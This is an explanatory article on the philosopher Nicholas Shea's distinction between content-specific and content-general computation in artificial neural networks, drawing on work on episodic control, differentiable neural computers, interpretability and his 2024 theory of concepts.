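# Nicholas Shea on content-specific and content-general computation in neural networks

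## Before 2021: neural networks and the problem of memory

Nicholas Shea is a British philosopher of cognitive science and a professor at the Institute of Philosophy, University of London. He works mainly on mental representation, or how a physical state inside a brain or a machine can stand for something else. His 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, won the Lakatos Award in the philosophy of science. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) distinguished two kinds of steps in processing representations. Content-specific steps work only because of what their particular inputs and outputs represent, while content-general steps (he wrote "non-content-specific") work whatever the subject matter. He argued that human-like AI needs both. The distinction grew out of a practical problem with the standard neural networks of the 2010s,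 which kept no separate record of the past until engineers began to give them one.

### What a trained network holds

A representation is a physical state that stands for something, and its content is what it stands for. Rupert's commentary *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2021), which shares its title with Shea's book, gives some standard examples. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, respond to particular places, and the brain uses their activity to build a map of its surroundings. Computational models of vision contain edge detectors, which help match part of an image to a stored category.

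In an artificial neural network, the physical states are levels of activity in simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. On Shea's account, the representation is the whole pattern of activation across a layer, not the activity of a single unit. If a layer had three units, the pattern (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) might stand for a wheel and (0.2, 0.8, 0.7) for a leaf, although the third unit is equally active in both. Shea's claims concern the steps from one pattern to the next, not the arithmetic, which is the same in every unit, or the ordinary computer that simulates the network.

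A basic deep network has many such layers, maps inputs to outputs, and has no separate memory store. Engineers train it on labelled examples, such as photographs labelled "train" or "cherry". After each batch, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, one region of the space of possible images leads to "train" and another to "cherry". Shea describes the result as a large set of input-output dispositions, all present at once in the same weights. He says that, to a first approximation, knowing which images should be classified as "train" doesn't help in deciding which should be classified as "cherry".

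Anything the finished network retains from its training is in its weights, not in copies of the training photographs. Each weight serves many dispositions, so new learning can overwrite old. For example, an output unit with two inputs, each weighted 0.5, correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 1). For the input (1, 0), it gives 0.5 when the right answer is 0. If the unit is then trained only on (1, 0), the first weight falls to 0, while the second stays the same because it has no effect on the output for that input. The unit now gives the right answer for (1, 0) but gives 0.5 instead of 1 for (1, 1). Training that alternated between the two inputs would have found weights of 0 and 1, which give the right answer for both.

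Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. They can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones and changing the weights in very small steps, but this makes learning slow. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) report in *Neural Episodic Control* that deep Q-networks, which learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, needed more than 200 hours of play to reach scores that a person reaches in about two.

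Shea still thinks such networks are probably a good model of tasks that people perform quickly and without deliberation, such as recognising an object. Training is laborious, but a trained network produces answers quickly.

### Two older complaints

Philosophers objected to neural networks long before deep learning. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that such networks lack representations built from recombinable parts. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this ability automatically, since both thoughts use the same parts. A network that had one unstructured state for each thought could have the first thought and lack the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might serve as the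 hardware for a symbol system, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, explains the dilemma this creates. If a network theory cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind, and if it explains systematicity by having the network implement a symbol system, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

Shea agrees that recombinable parts matter, but his 2021 paper developed from a point Fodor and Pylyshyn mentioned only in passing, that a network's weights are its only form of memory.

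The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and A. P. King made the problem of memory central to their case in *Memory and the computational brain* (2010). Their chapter on computing architectures begins with look-up tables, adds machines that can change internal state, and ends with machines that have memory registers. To see why registers matter, suppose an animal should turn left at a lone pine today because it saw nearly ripe fruit somewhere else several days ago. The right response depends on the present input, the earlier one, and anything relevant that happened in between. A machine without a memory store must already be in a state that disposes it to respond correctly after each possible history.

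The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If any of 10 inputs can occur at each of 6 steps, there are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 sequences to prepare for, and a seventh step makes it ten million. Gallistel and King call this the "infinitude of the possible". A machine with read-write memory needs only six entries for the same six steps, and can look up whichever ones matter later.

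The store helps only if the machine can also use what it reads efficiently. To show how it can, Gallistel and King point out that a function of many arguments can be broken into a chain of functions of two arguments, each after the first taking the previous result as an input. A machine can add six digits by using one adder five times, whereas a look-up table for the same sum would need a million lines. But the adder has to receive both numbers together, so something must hold the running total and the remaining digits until the adder is ready for them.

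They also relied on a proof in the theory of computation about the limits of finite-state automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Finally, they argued from history that in some eighty years of building computers, every useful machine had kept its memory separate from its processor.

Shea accepts only part of Gallistel and King's argument. The theory of computation implies that a powerful computer must in some sense write information down and read it back later, but it does not settle whether ordinary training gives a network a way to do this without a separate store. For this point he cites Morgan's *Against neuroclassicism* (2020), which criticizes the view that cognition depends on classical computing mechanisms in the nervous system, with processing separate from read-write memory. Shea also notes that a deep network as a whole is not a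 look-up table, because later layers can reuse what an early layer has computed. That weakens the argument based on the count of a million, because the million are cases a network must get right, and a network that has found a regularity can cover many of them with the same weights.

*Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review on a philosophy site, criticises Gallistel and King for never defining "neural network" and points out that a digital computer is a very specialised kind of neural network. An article on language comprehension in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* reports that the brain circuits that store linguistic knowledge also carry out computations on it, and treats this as evidence against the separation of memory from computation.

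So the argument does not prove that networks need a separate store, and Shea does not use it as a proof. He keeps its contrast between two ways of dealing with the past, which he finds in two techniques that engineers had already tried. He takes both from a 2019 review of reinforcement learning by Botvinick and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained with rewards for its actions instead of correct answers.

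### Learning without changing the weights

Meta-reinforcement learning uses a recurrent network, in which activity at one step feeds into the next, with no added memory store. Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), and Duan and colleagues in the same year developed the version that Shea discusses. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), the network receives the current state of its environment, the latest reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. It then produces an action that also depends on activity carried over from earlier steps. Training on a family of related tasks slowly adjusts the network's weights, which can then stay fixed.

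Suppose each task offers a new pair of pictures, one of which is rewarded more often. When the network chooses the left-hand picture and gets a reward, its pattern of activity shifts in a way that makes it more likely to choose that picture next time. If the odds then reverse, a run of unrewarded choices shifts the pattern back. The network's choices follow the rewards much as they would under a learning algorithm, even though its weights stay the same.

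Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activity serves as a belief state, a running summary of which task in the family the network is probably facing. Their illustrative experiments supported this. If they are right, the network is fast because it only has to identify the task from among kinds it has already practised. According to the *Survey*, these systems came close to the best known algorithms on simple problems, while complex problems were left for future research. Pritzel and colleagues expected training to take much longer as tasks grew more complex.

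The idea also had some success as a theory of the brain. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, a 2023 primer, describes how Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works in this way. It also reports a later experiment by Hattori and colleagues on a task in which the rewarded option switches. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while adjustment within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

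Shea thinks meta-reinforcement learning shows that trained dispositions can do more than Gallistel and King supposed. He makes the same point about language models such as GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in their input. But he thinks the number of possible histories is still a problem, because the network retains an input only by moving into a state suited to whatever might come next, and training has to prepare those states in advance.

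### Writing the past down

The other technique gives the system explicit memory, a stored record that it can retrieve and compute with. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built a simple version for video games. Their program kept a growing table of the highest return it had obtained from each action it had tried in each state of the game. The return is the total later reward, usually with distant rewards counting for less. In a familiar state, the program chose the action with the highest recorded return. In a new state, it estimated each action's return by averaging the returns recorded for the most similar states.

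Pritzel and colleagues refined this in 2017. A deep network, itself slowly improving, turned each screen into a list of numbers, so that similarity became distance between lists. Closer memories then counted for more, with each memory weighted by one over its squared distance from the new state. (They also added 0.001 to the squared distance, which prevents division by zero and makes no real difference here.) Suppose the program has three memories of a certain action:

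| Squared distance from the new state | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.75 | | 12 |

The estimate for that action is 12 ÷ 1.75, or about 6.9. The plain average that Blundell and colleagues used would give about 4.7. If a second action had an estimate of 6, the program would choose the first action under the weighted rule and the second under the plain one.

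A single good experience could change behaviour at once, because recording it did not disturb the other entries. In a three-dimensional maze game where the player collects apples and avoids lemons, Blundell and colleagues' program needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level that took A3C, a standard deep learning method of the time, more than 40 million. Fewer than one state in a thousand in the maze game exactly matched a stored one, so the program was not simply replaying old moves. Across 57 Atari games, Pritzel and colleagues' program had a median score of 54.6% of human level after 10 million frames, against 22.4% for the best of the deep networks without such a store. By 40 million frames that network had overtaken it, 89.0% to 83.3%. The stored record helped most at the start, when slow training had had little time to work.

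The drawback is that searching the memories takes more computation as their number grows. With three memories, the program computes three distances for each action it considers. Blundell and colleagues allowed up to a million entries per action in their Atari experiments, each a list of 64 numbers, so an exhaustive search of a full table would take a million distances and 64 million subtractions for each action at every decision. Doubling the table would double the work. Pritzel and colleagues capped the store at 500,000 memories per action, used only the 50 nearest, and found them with an approximate search that avoids checking every entry but can miss a close neighbour. Shea regards the growing computation as inherent in the approach, though he thinks it can be eased. He notes that the hippocampus seems to recall one or a few relevant memories directly by their content.

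Shea looks most closely at the differentiable neural computer, which Graves, Wayne and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). It connects a neural network, called the controller, to a memory grid in which each row holds a list of numbers. To read by content, the controller outputs another list of numbers as a key. The system compares the key with every row and returns a blend of the rows, weighted towards the closest matches. Other mechanisms find free rows for new entries and record the order in which rows were written, so that the system can step through a sequence forwards or backwards. Every part is smooth enough for backpropagation, so training can shape how the system uses its memory along with everything else. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) compares the controller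 to a computer's processor and the memory grid to its RAM.

Graves and colleagues tested the differentiable neural computer on short stories with questions, on graphs (networks of labelled points and links), and on a puzzle with movable blocks. They compared it with an LSTM, a recurrent network that holds recent information in its own activity and has no external store. In the easiest graph task, the system had to follow a route through a random graph and report where it ended. The best LSTM they found averaged 37% accuracy on the first lesson after almost two million training examples. The differentiable neural computer averaged 98.8% on the final lesson after about one million.

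They then gave it real and invented graphs without retraining. On part of the London Underground map, it followed seven-step routes with 98.8% accuracy but found the shortest path between stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time. On an invented family tree, it answered questions such as who Freya's maternal great uncle was with 81.8% accuracy, although the tree's description listed only close relations such as parent and child. They trained each system 20 times on the block puzzle, and only the differentiable neural computer completed the course of lessons.

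The gap between the two systems is too wide to put down to luck in training. Still, the tasks were small and artificial, the memory never exceeded 512 rows, and all the experiments except the story questions depended on lessons of carefully increasing difficulty. The design later proved hard to scale up, as Shea acknowledges, and AI has since moved far beyond all the systems described here. Shea took from this work a remark by Graves and colleagues about why the memory helped. It provided extra room, but they also stressed that a system with such a store can apply the same procedure to different contents by reading from different places.

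## The 2021 paper: two styles of computation

Shea built his definition on that remark. *Mind & Language* accepted his paper on 14 May 2021 and published it online on 5 October. It appeared in print in January 2023, so later writers often date it to that year. When Shea wrote it, GPT-3 was the best-known large language model and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

### Why a step works

Shea calls a computational step, or transition, faithful to content if its output is true, or likely to be true, when its inputs are true. He defines a content-specific step as one that is faithful "only because of the specific contents represented at input and output", whereas a content-general step is faithful whatever its inputs are about.

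An image classifier that labels images of trains works by content-specific steps. The label "train" is usually right because the images that lead to it usually show trains. If those images usually showed cherries, the same step would usually produce the wrong label.

In the inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies", the conclusion still follows from the premises if "robin" replaces "sparrow" throughout. A system that reasons this way about sparrows can also infer from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" that Oleg is skittish. By contrast, a system that has learned to expect dogs to bark has learned nothing about whether parrots fly.

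A step's reliability doesn't determine whether it is content-specific or content-general. The step from "this is a square" to "this has four sides" can never go wrong, but it is content-specific because inferring one property from another would fail for most other pairs of properties. The step from "nearly all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is content-general because the same pattern works equally well for robins and meerkats, even though it will occasionally go wrong.

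The definition is less clear about memorised answers. A machine could store a list of a thousand valid arguments, one of them about Abe. Its step to "Abe flies" would be correct whatever "sparrow" meant, so the definition, read literally, makes the step content-general. But the machine could do nothing with a new argument about Oleg. Shea also describes content-general computation as performing the same procedure on many different data, which this machine doesn't do. The two descriptions usually agree, but when they don't, the second is a better guide to what a system can do with new inputs.

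### The same arithmetic everywhere

Every unit in a neural network does the same arithmetic whatever the input is. Shea argues that this does not make every step content-general, because the arithmetic of individual units is the wrong level of description.

In the earlier example, the pattern (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) stands for a wheel and (0.2, 0.8, 0.7) for a leaf. If the next unit has weights of 1, −1 and 0, its total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the wheel and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the leaf. If a positive total means "part of a vehicle", both answers are right. If the first pattern had stood for a leaf and the second for a wheel, the sums would still be correct, but both answers would be wrong. So although the arithmetic is general, the step from "wheel" to "part of a vehicle" works only because of what the patterns represent.

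Shea accepts that general principles operate at lower levels, down to the physics of the chips. His claim is about the level at which engineers train the network to do its task. Without some restriction of this kind, even a look-up table would count as content-general, because a machine reads every row in the same way.

Convolution, in which an image network applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, raises a similar worry. Shea answers that this makes the network general across locations but still specific to contents. The network treats an arrangement of edges the same way wherever it appears in the picture, but may treat a different arrangement differently.

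### The argument and its premises

Shea doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary training gives basic deep networks mostly content-specific steps.
2. Content-specific steps scale badly when the right response depends on the past.
3. Networks with an added memory do better, partly because they apply one procedure to whatever they retrieve.

Therefore, human-like AI needs both content-specific and content-general steps.

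All three premises are at least partly empirical. Shea says this explicitly about the first, and adds that researchers had done relatively little work on what happens inside deep networks. He expects the first premise to be true because engineers train the whole network on a large collection of separate input-output pairs, which favors content-specific steps.

Shea cites a 2015 analysis by Güçlü and van Gerven as evidence from a real network. They studied an eight-layer image classifier trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. For each of the 1,888 feature detectors in the first five layers, they found the images that activated it most and reconstructed what it was responding to. A participant then sorted the reconstructions into nine classes, ranging from blobs and edges to whole objects. In the first layer, 99% were simple features such as edges and contrasts. In the next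 layers, most were contours, shapes and textures, and by the fifth layer, 55% were complex features such as object parts and entire objects.

Shea infers that the network turns one arrangement of edges into one shape and a different arrangement into another. Its steps would then be more like a collection of learned expectations, such as that dogs bark, than a single operation applied to everything. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the participant classified what each layer responds to, not how one layer's activity produces the next layer's. The progression from simple to complex features also has exceptions. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes units in the top layers of image networks that respond to simple orientation and show no preference for complex objects.

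Güçlü and van Gerven mainly aimed to match the layers of the network to areas of the human visual system. *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* reports a different test, in which brain activity drove the network directly and early layers did not match early brain areas. This dispute doesn't affect Shea's argument, which depends only on the findings about the network.

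In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) later added a more direct example from Olah and colleagues (2020), who examined the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its units detect fur oriented left or right. These lead to units that detect dog heads facing left or right, and then to units that detect dog heads facing either way. This sequence seems unlikely to be faithful for any subject other than dogs. However, Olah and colleagues looked at single units, and Shea acknowledges that many computations probably operate on patterns across many units.

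So the first premise has fair support for image classifiers and much less for other networks. Shea himself limits it, allowing that a suitable task and a rich enough architecture might lead parts of a network to learn content-general steps. His example is the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. Some of its components seemed to specialise in relatively content-general work, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence, or tracking which expressions refer to the same thing. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, cites Shea's paper for the view that modern networks compute in both ways.

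The second premise has the weakest support. The number of possible histories does grow exponentially, as Gallistel and King argued, but how many of them a trained network must handle separately is an empirical question, and Shea offers no measurements. He says the resources required are reflected in the number of adjustable weights in large networks, 175 billion in GPT-3. But GPT-3's weights also store a great deal of knowledge about language and the world, so their number is poor evidence of how many weights a network needs to deal with the past.

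The third premise claims that added memory helps and that a general procedure is part of the reason. Experiments on episodic control and the differentiable neural computer support the first claim, but the second is harder to show. Episodic control certainly has such a procedure, because its designers wrote the formula that compares the current state with each stored one. In the differentiable neural computer, training shapes how the system uses its memory, so it is less obvious what the system does.

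The tests on graphs give some indication. Graves and colleagues trained the system on graphs with random labels and random connections, so remembering facts about one graph's labels would not have helped with the next graph. When they gave it the London Underground map, it wrote each link to its own row of memory as a starting station, a destination and a line. It then had to follow a seven-step route from Victoria. One reading mechanism went through the stored instructions in order, while another searched for the row that matched the current station and line. At the last step, the system had to take the Central line east from Oxford Circus, so it searched with the destination left blank, and the matching row supplied Tottenham Court Road. The same kind of search works for any station on any map in memory.

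This is good evidence that the system had learned a procedure that did not depend on particular stations. It is weaker evidence that the procedure explains the system's advantage over the LSTM, because the differentiable neural computer had both a larger store and built-in ways of searching it. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Even if all three premises are true, they give no reason to keep content-specific steps once a system has content-general ones, so the conclusion needs further support. Shea's reason for keeping them is that they can take much less computation. A trained network recognises a cherry almost at once, while general procedures can have to consider an enormous number of possibilities. If a game allows 30 moves at each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences to consider. Shea also argues that human thought combines the two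 styles, with concepts as the link between them. The argument therefore supports a hybrid, but it doesn't show that the content-general part has to come from a separate memory store.

### Memory, variables and roles

Although Shea arrived at the distinction by way of memory systems, he holds that neither explicit memory nor content-general computation requires the other. An LSTM, for example, has explicit memory without content-general computation. Shea counts what it keeps in its activity as explicit memory, though temporary, but the network uses what it has kept as one more input to its trained dispositions.

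A system can also compute in a content-general way without explicit memory, by applying a general procedure to its current inputs. For example, it could compare two pictures shown side by side by calculating the distance between the activation patterns they produce, using the same calculation whatever the pictures show.

Shea still thinks the two work especially well together. He suspects that a store that can keep growing encourages general procedures, though he doesn't test this. The idea is plausible, because a step that works only for particular entries is no use when a new kind of entry arrives. Graves and colleagues showed that they could enlarge their system's memory after training without retraining it, which would be difficult if it had learned a separate response for each row.

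A system can learn the general procedure without engineers building it in. Shea cites Chen and colleagues (2021), whose system learned to identify which item played a given role in a story, even when the right answer went against correlations in its training data. That system was also a differentiable neural computer, so the result doesn't show that a basic deep network could learn the same thing.

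Computer scientists already had a name for something close to content-general computation. Variable binding means temporarily assigning a value to a placeholder, so that a rule stated over placeholders can be applied to it. Shea argues that his category is broader, and compares two inferences:

- All sparrows fly. Abe is a sparrow. Therefore, Abe flies.
- (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1. Therefore, 2x = x² + 1 − (x − 1)².

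In the algebra, adding 2x to both sides and subtracting (x − 1)² from both gives the conclusion. The conclusion holds for every number, and a person can derive it without knowing what x is. Every term in the inference about Abe already stands for something, but the inference would work equally well with other terms. Both inferences are content-general, but only the algebra uses variables.

Graves and colleagues had treated variables and general procedures as belonging together. Shea thinks the generality is what matters, because episodic control applies its formula to particular stored memories rather than to variables.

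In his 2024 book, Shea argues that the inference about Abe can follow the pattern "All F are G, a is F, therefore a is G" without using variables, because a system can conform to a pattern without storing it. The pattern may just be our description of what the system does with sparrows, robins and everything else. He adds that content-specific steps can also use variables. If people have a special mental mechanism for detecting cheats, as some psychologists have proposed, it might use placeholders that only people and social exchanges can fill.

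Role-filler independence is the ability to represent a role, such as "parent of", in the same way regardless of who fills it. Shea illustrates it with a Romanov family tree made of portraits joined by lines. A line represents descent in the same way whichever portraits it joins, but each portrait shows a particular person, so the tree contains no variables. He contrasts this tree with the branching diagram that Charles Darwin sketched in a notebook in 1837, which uses variables.

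Role-filler independence concerns how a system represents things, whereas content-generality is a feature of its computational steps. The distance calculation in episodic control can be content-general even though the list of numbers describing a screen has no roles like "parent of" to fill. But Shea says that content-general reasoning about structured thoughts needs something like role-filler independence. If "sparrow" changed its meaning between the first premise and the second, the premises would not support any conclusion about Abe.

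Family trees also show that the boundary isn't sharp. Suppose a system moves from "Ann is Bob's parent" and "Bob is Carl's parent" to "Ann is Carl's grandparent". This step is general about people, because it works for any three of them, but specific to parenthood, because it would fail for "friend of". In the 2024 book, Shea accepts that the difference is a matter of degree, and Millière argues the same about the computations in deep networks.

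### Is it just symbolic versus subsymbolic?

Shea's distinction between two styles of computation differs from cognitive scientists' long-standing contrast between symbolic systems, such as conventional computer programs, and subsymbolic ones, such as neural networks. He says that "symbolic" covers several properties that often occur together, including explicit storage, recombinable parts, models of the world and the use of rules. His distinction concerns how a system processes its representations, which he argues can vary independently of the other properties.

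Shea begins with compositionality, the ability to build representations from parts that can be recombined, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked. A deep network can learn to pick out the objects in an image and still process them by content-specific steps. Conversely, episodic control applies a general formula to stored game screens that are plain lists of numbers. He concedes that each record has a little structure, because it pairs a screen with the reward that followed, but this is nothing like the structure of a sentence.

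Content-specific computation is different from modularity. Modularity is the idea, which Fodor made famous in 1983, that parts of the mind work quickly and automatically on one kind of input, largely cut off from what the rest of the mind knows. Many deep networks behave like this. But Fodor thought a module had its own database, to which it could apply content-general rules. And a recurrent network can compute in a content-specific way even when signals from its higher layers influence its lower ones, which makes it less like a module.

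Shea separates content-general computation from model-based learning in one direction only. A model-based system represents how its environment works, such as which positions can follow from a move in Go, and can use this to plan. A model-free system learns only how good each action tends to be. Shea agrees that model-based systems often use content-general procedures, but points out that model-free ones can too. Suppose a program estimates the value of an action as 4, receives a reward of 10, and moves its estimate halfway towards the reward, to 7. It can use the same formula for every action in every state, with no model of the environment. Shea gives no example of the reverse case, a model-based system that works entirely by content-specific steps.

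Lake and colleagues (2017) argued that the deeper contrast was between systems that build models and systems that only recognise patterns. Shea thinks instead that their hybrid systems get their advantage from content-general computation, not from having a model as such. His model-free example shows that general procedures don't require a model, but it doesn't show which of the two gives the hybrids their advantage.

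Shea's distinction is closest to the old one between rules and associations, and in this paper he offers it as a way to make that old distinction precise. A rule that goes from "x and y" to "x" works the same way whatever x and y are, while an association is a learned step from particular inputs to particular outputs.

Shea is more modest in his 2024 book than in the 2021 paper about how new the distinction is. He says that in one sense he is describing a familiar distinction in a somewhat new way, and that classical systems and neural networks could in principle each take both kinds of step. A typical computer program and a basic deep network fall on opposite sides of either distinction. Shea's is most useful for mixed cases such as episodic control, where a neural network supplies the representations and a general formula compares them.

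## The 2024 book: concepts as the link between the two styles

In 2021 Shea argued that human concepts take part in both styles of computation and connect them, but gave the idea only a few pages. In *Concepts at the Interface*, he develops it into a theory of deliberate thought, starting with a more careful definition of the two styles.

### A definition built on logical words

Under the 2021 definition, a content-general step is faithful whatever its inputs are about. If the definition is read strictly, hardly any inference qualifies. The book's standard example is the inference from "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" to "Socrates is mortal". Like the inference about Abe the sparrow, it still works with a different subject matter, but it fails if "some" replaces "all". For example, "Some humans are bald" and "Socrates is human" don't imply that Socrates is bald.

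Shea deals with this by making an exception for words such as "all", "and" and "if", which he calls broadly-logical terms. On the new definition, a step is content-general if its faithfulness depends at most on the content of broadly-logical terms, and content-specific if it depends on the content of anything else.

The step from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet" is content-specific, because the conclusion doesn't follow if you replace "raining" with "windy". The example comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in 1953 that this is not a logical inference with a missing premise, "if it rains, the streets get wet", and Shea agrees. Someone who represents that premise and reasons from it takes a content-general step, because the pattern "if p then q; p; therefore q" works for any p and q. So two people can reach the same conclusion from the same observation by different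 kinds of computation.

Experiments can sometimes distinguish the two styles. Lea, Mulligan and Walton (2005) had people read a story in which Nathan would miss his chance to give a wedding speech if he arrived after the food. He arrived late, but the groom's mother later praised his speech. Readers slowed down at this contradiction only if they had read the "if" sentence shortly before learning that he was late, or if something had reminded them of it. Readers needed no such premise to notice a problem when a delicate vase was still whole after someone threw it at a wall.

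Bayesian updating is close to the content-general end. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the new evidence given that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 0.2 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.9, while its only rival starts at 0.8 and gives the evidence 0.3. The products are 0.18 and 0.24, so the first hypothesis rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43. The calculation is the same whether the hypotheses are about illnesses or burglars. But exact updating usually takes too much computation, so brains have to approximate, and an approximation may work better for some subjects than for others. For instance, one that tracks only the two most likely hypotheses will do badly when dozens are equally likely.

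Shea therefore treats the difference as one of degree. The wider the range of subjects a step works for, the more content-general it is. This largely follows from his definition, because he identifies broadly-logical terms as those that generally applicable patterns of inference depend on, and a pattern can be more or less generally applicable. Even the step from "all emeralds observed so far have been green" to "other emeralds are green" is not completely general. As the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out, the same step fails for strange enough properties. All emeralds observed so far have also been "green if first observed before 2100, and otherwise blue", but nobody expects emeralds first observed after 2100 to be blue. Rough mental arithmetic is somewhere in the middle. It works for both apples and soldiers, but only because the representations stand for quantities.

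### Two hard cases

The new definition gives awkward results for two systems that Shea uses as examples. He does not analyse them in the way that follows.

In the book, Shea cites two networks whose internal steps seem closely tailored to their subject. One is InceptionV1, with its dog-head detectors. The other is a small transformer from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again at 0, so 100 + 20 gave 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but still did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

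Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did this. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and scores every possible answer by how closely its own angle matches the total. It does this at five speeds of rotation, or frequencies. At one frequency, each number is 14/113 of a full turn further round than the one before. A wrong answer that is 8 too high is then off by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full circle. Its score, the cosine of the gap, is 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At another frequency, each number is 35/113 of a turn further round, and the same wrong answer is almost half a turn out, with a score of −0.990. When the network adds up the scores from all five frequencies, the right answer has clearly the highest total. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% improved it slightly.

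This procedure is content-specific on the 2024 definition, as Shea says. It works only because the inputs stand for numbers and the output for their sum on that clock, and it would give wrong answers if the task were multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) likewise describes the method as elegant but specific to modular addition. Yet the network applies this one procedure to every pair. Shea said in 2021 that, in a content-specific step, the right treatment of one input reveals little about the right treatment of others, so he expected such steps to need a lot of training and many weights. Here, training on 30% of the pairs was enough for the network to get the rest right. So a step can be content-specific without needing the amount of training and number of weights that Shea associates with content-specific computation.

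Generalising from this one network would be risky. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

Episodic control raises the opposite problem. Shea's 2021 paper uses it as a main example of content-general computation, because its averaging formula is the same for every state. But the resulting estimate is reliable only if states that are close together in the learnt space tend to have similar values. Suppose two screens in a maze game differ only in the colour of a ghost. Eating a blue ghost earns 10 points, and touching a red one loses 10. If the network places the two screens side by side, the formula will predict about 0 for any new screen close to both, whatever colour its ghost is. That estimate is useless even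 though the arithmetic is correct. Whether the step is faithful therefore depends on what the lists of numbers represent, which counts against calling it content-general.

Shea could reply that the inference about emeralds also needs suitable properties but works for a great many of them. Pritzel and colleagues used one formula for 57 games, with a network learning a suitable space for each. That is a fair reply, but episodic control is still much less general than the Socrates inference. A procedure can handle many inputs without working for many subjects. The modular addition network, for example, handles every input within one narrow subject. Episodic control covers many inputs and many games, but only because a network has first learned to arrange each game's states.

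### How one concept takes part in both

Shea uses "concept" to mean an element of deliberate thought that can be freely recombined with others and that gives access to stored information about its subject. He writes concepts in capitals, so CAT is the concept a person uses to think about cats.

Someone who sees a certain arrangement of shapes, colours and textures may think "that's a cat". Shea counts this as a content-specific step, like those of an image classifier. A person may also go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without imagining a barking dog or recalling the premise that dogs bark. That step is content-specific too, although it begins and ends with a complete thought. The same concept DOG can also appear in a content-general inference, such as "All dogs are mammals, Fido is a dog, therefore Fido is a mammal".

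Shea says it is an empirical question whether people really take direct steps between thoughts. Part of his evidence comes from Solomon and Barsalou (2004), who showed people pairs of words and asked whether one thing was part of the other. People rejected unrelated pairs, such as "pliers" and "river", faster than related but wrong ones, such as "donkey" and "mule". Another study found activity in perceptual areas of the brain only for the harder judgements. Shea infers that people settled the easy cases by the presence or absence of a direct link but needed imagery for the hard ones. But a mere association between words would explain the fast answers equally well, and Shea says that association is not enough for a direct step.

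Information can also move from one style to the other. A person who automatically recognises birds by their appearance may notice that everything they call a bird has a bill, and form the explicit belief "if it is a bird, it has a bill". They can then reason from this belief, ask whether it is true, or give it up. Rote learning goes the other way, as when a child first learns the explicit fact that 7 × 8 = 56 and later answers "56" automatically.

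### Labels and the models behind them

Shea thinks a concept can link the two styles of computation because, while in use, it is a temporary label in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. People can combine these labels about as freely as words. Each label also connects to informational models, which are organised stores of information such as mental maps, perceptual systems and collections of beliefs. Content-general reasoning operates on the labels, while much content-specific processing happens inside the models.

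For example, a shopper wonders whether a chair will fit in the car. The concepts in this thought call up visual and spatial representations, and the shopper imagines turning the chair before concluding that it will fit with the back seat down. This conclusion is also a thought made of concepts, so the shopper can consider it alongside the price and decide whether to buy the chair.

Simulations like this can provide answers that reasoning does not. Schwartz and Black (1999) asked people to predict when water would spill from different glasses as they tipped. People who tried to reason it out usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Their knowledge of pouring was evidently in systems for perception and movement, and they could use it by imagining the action.

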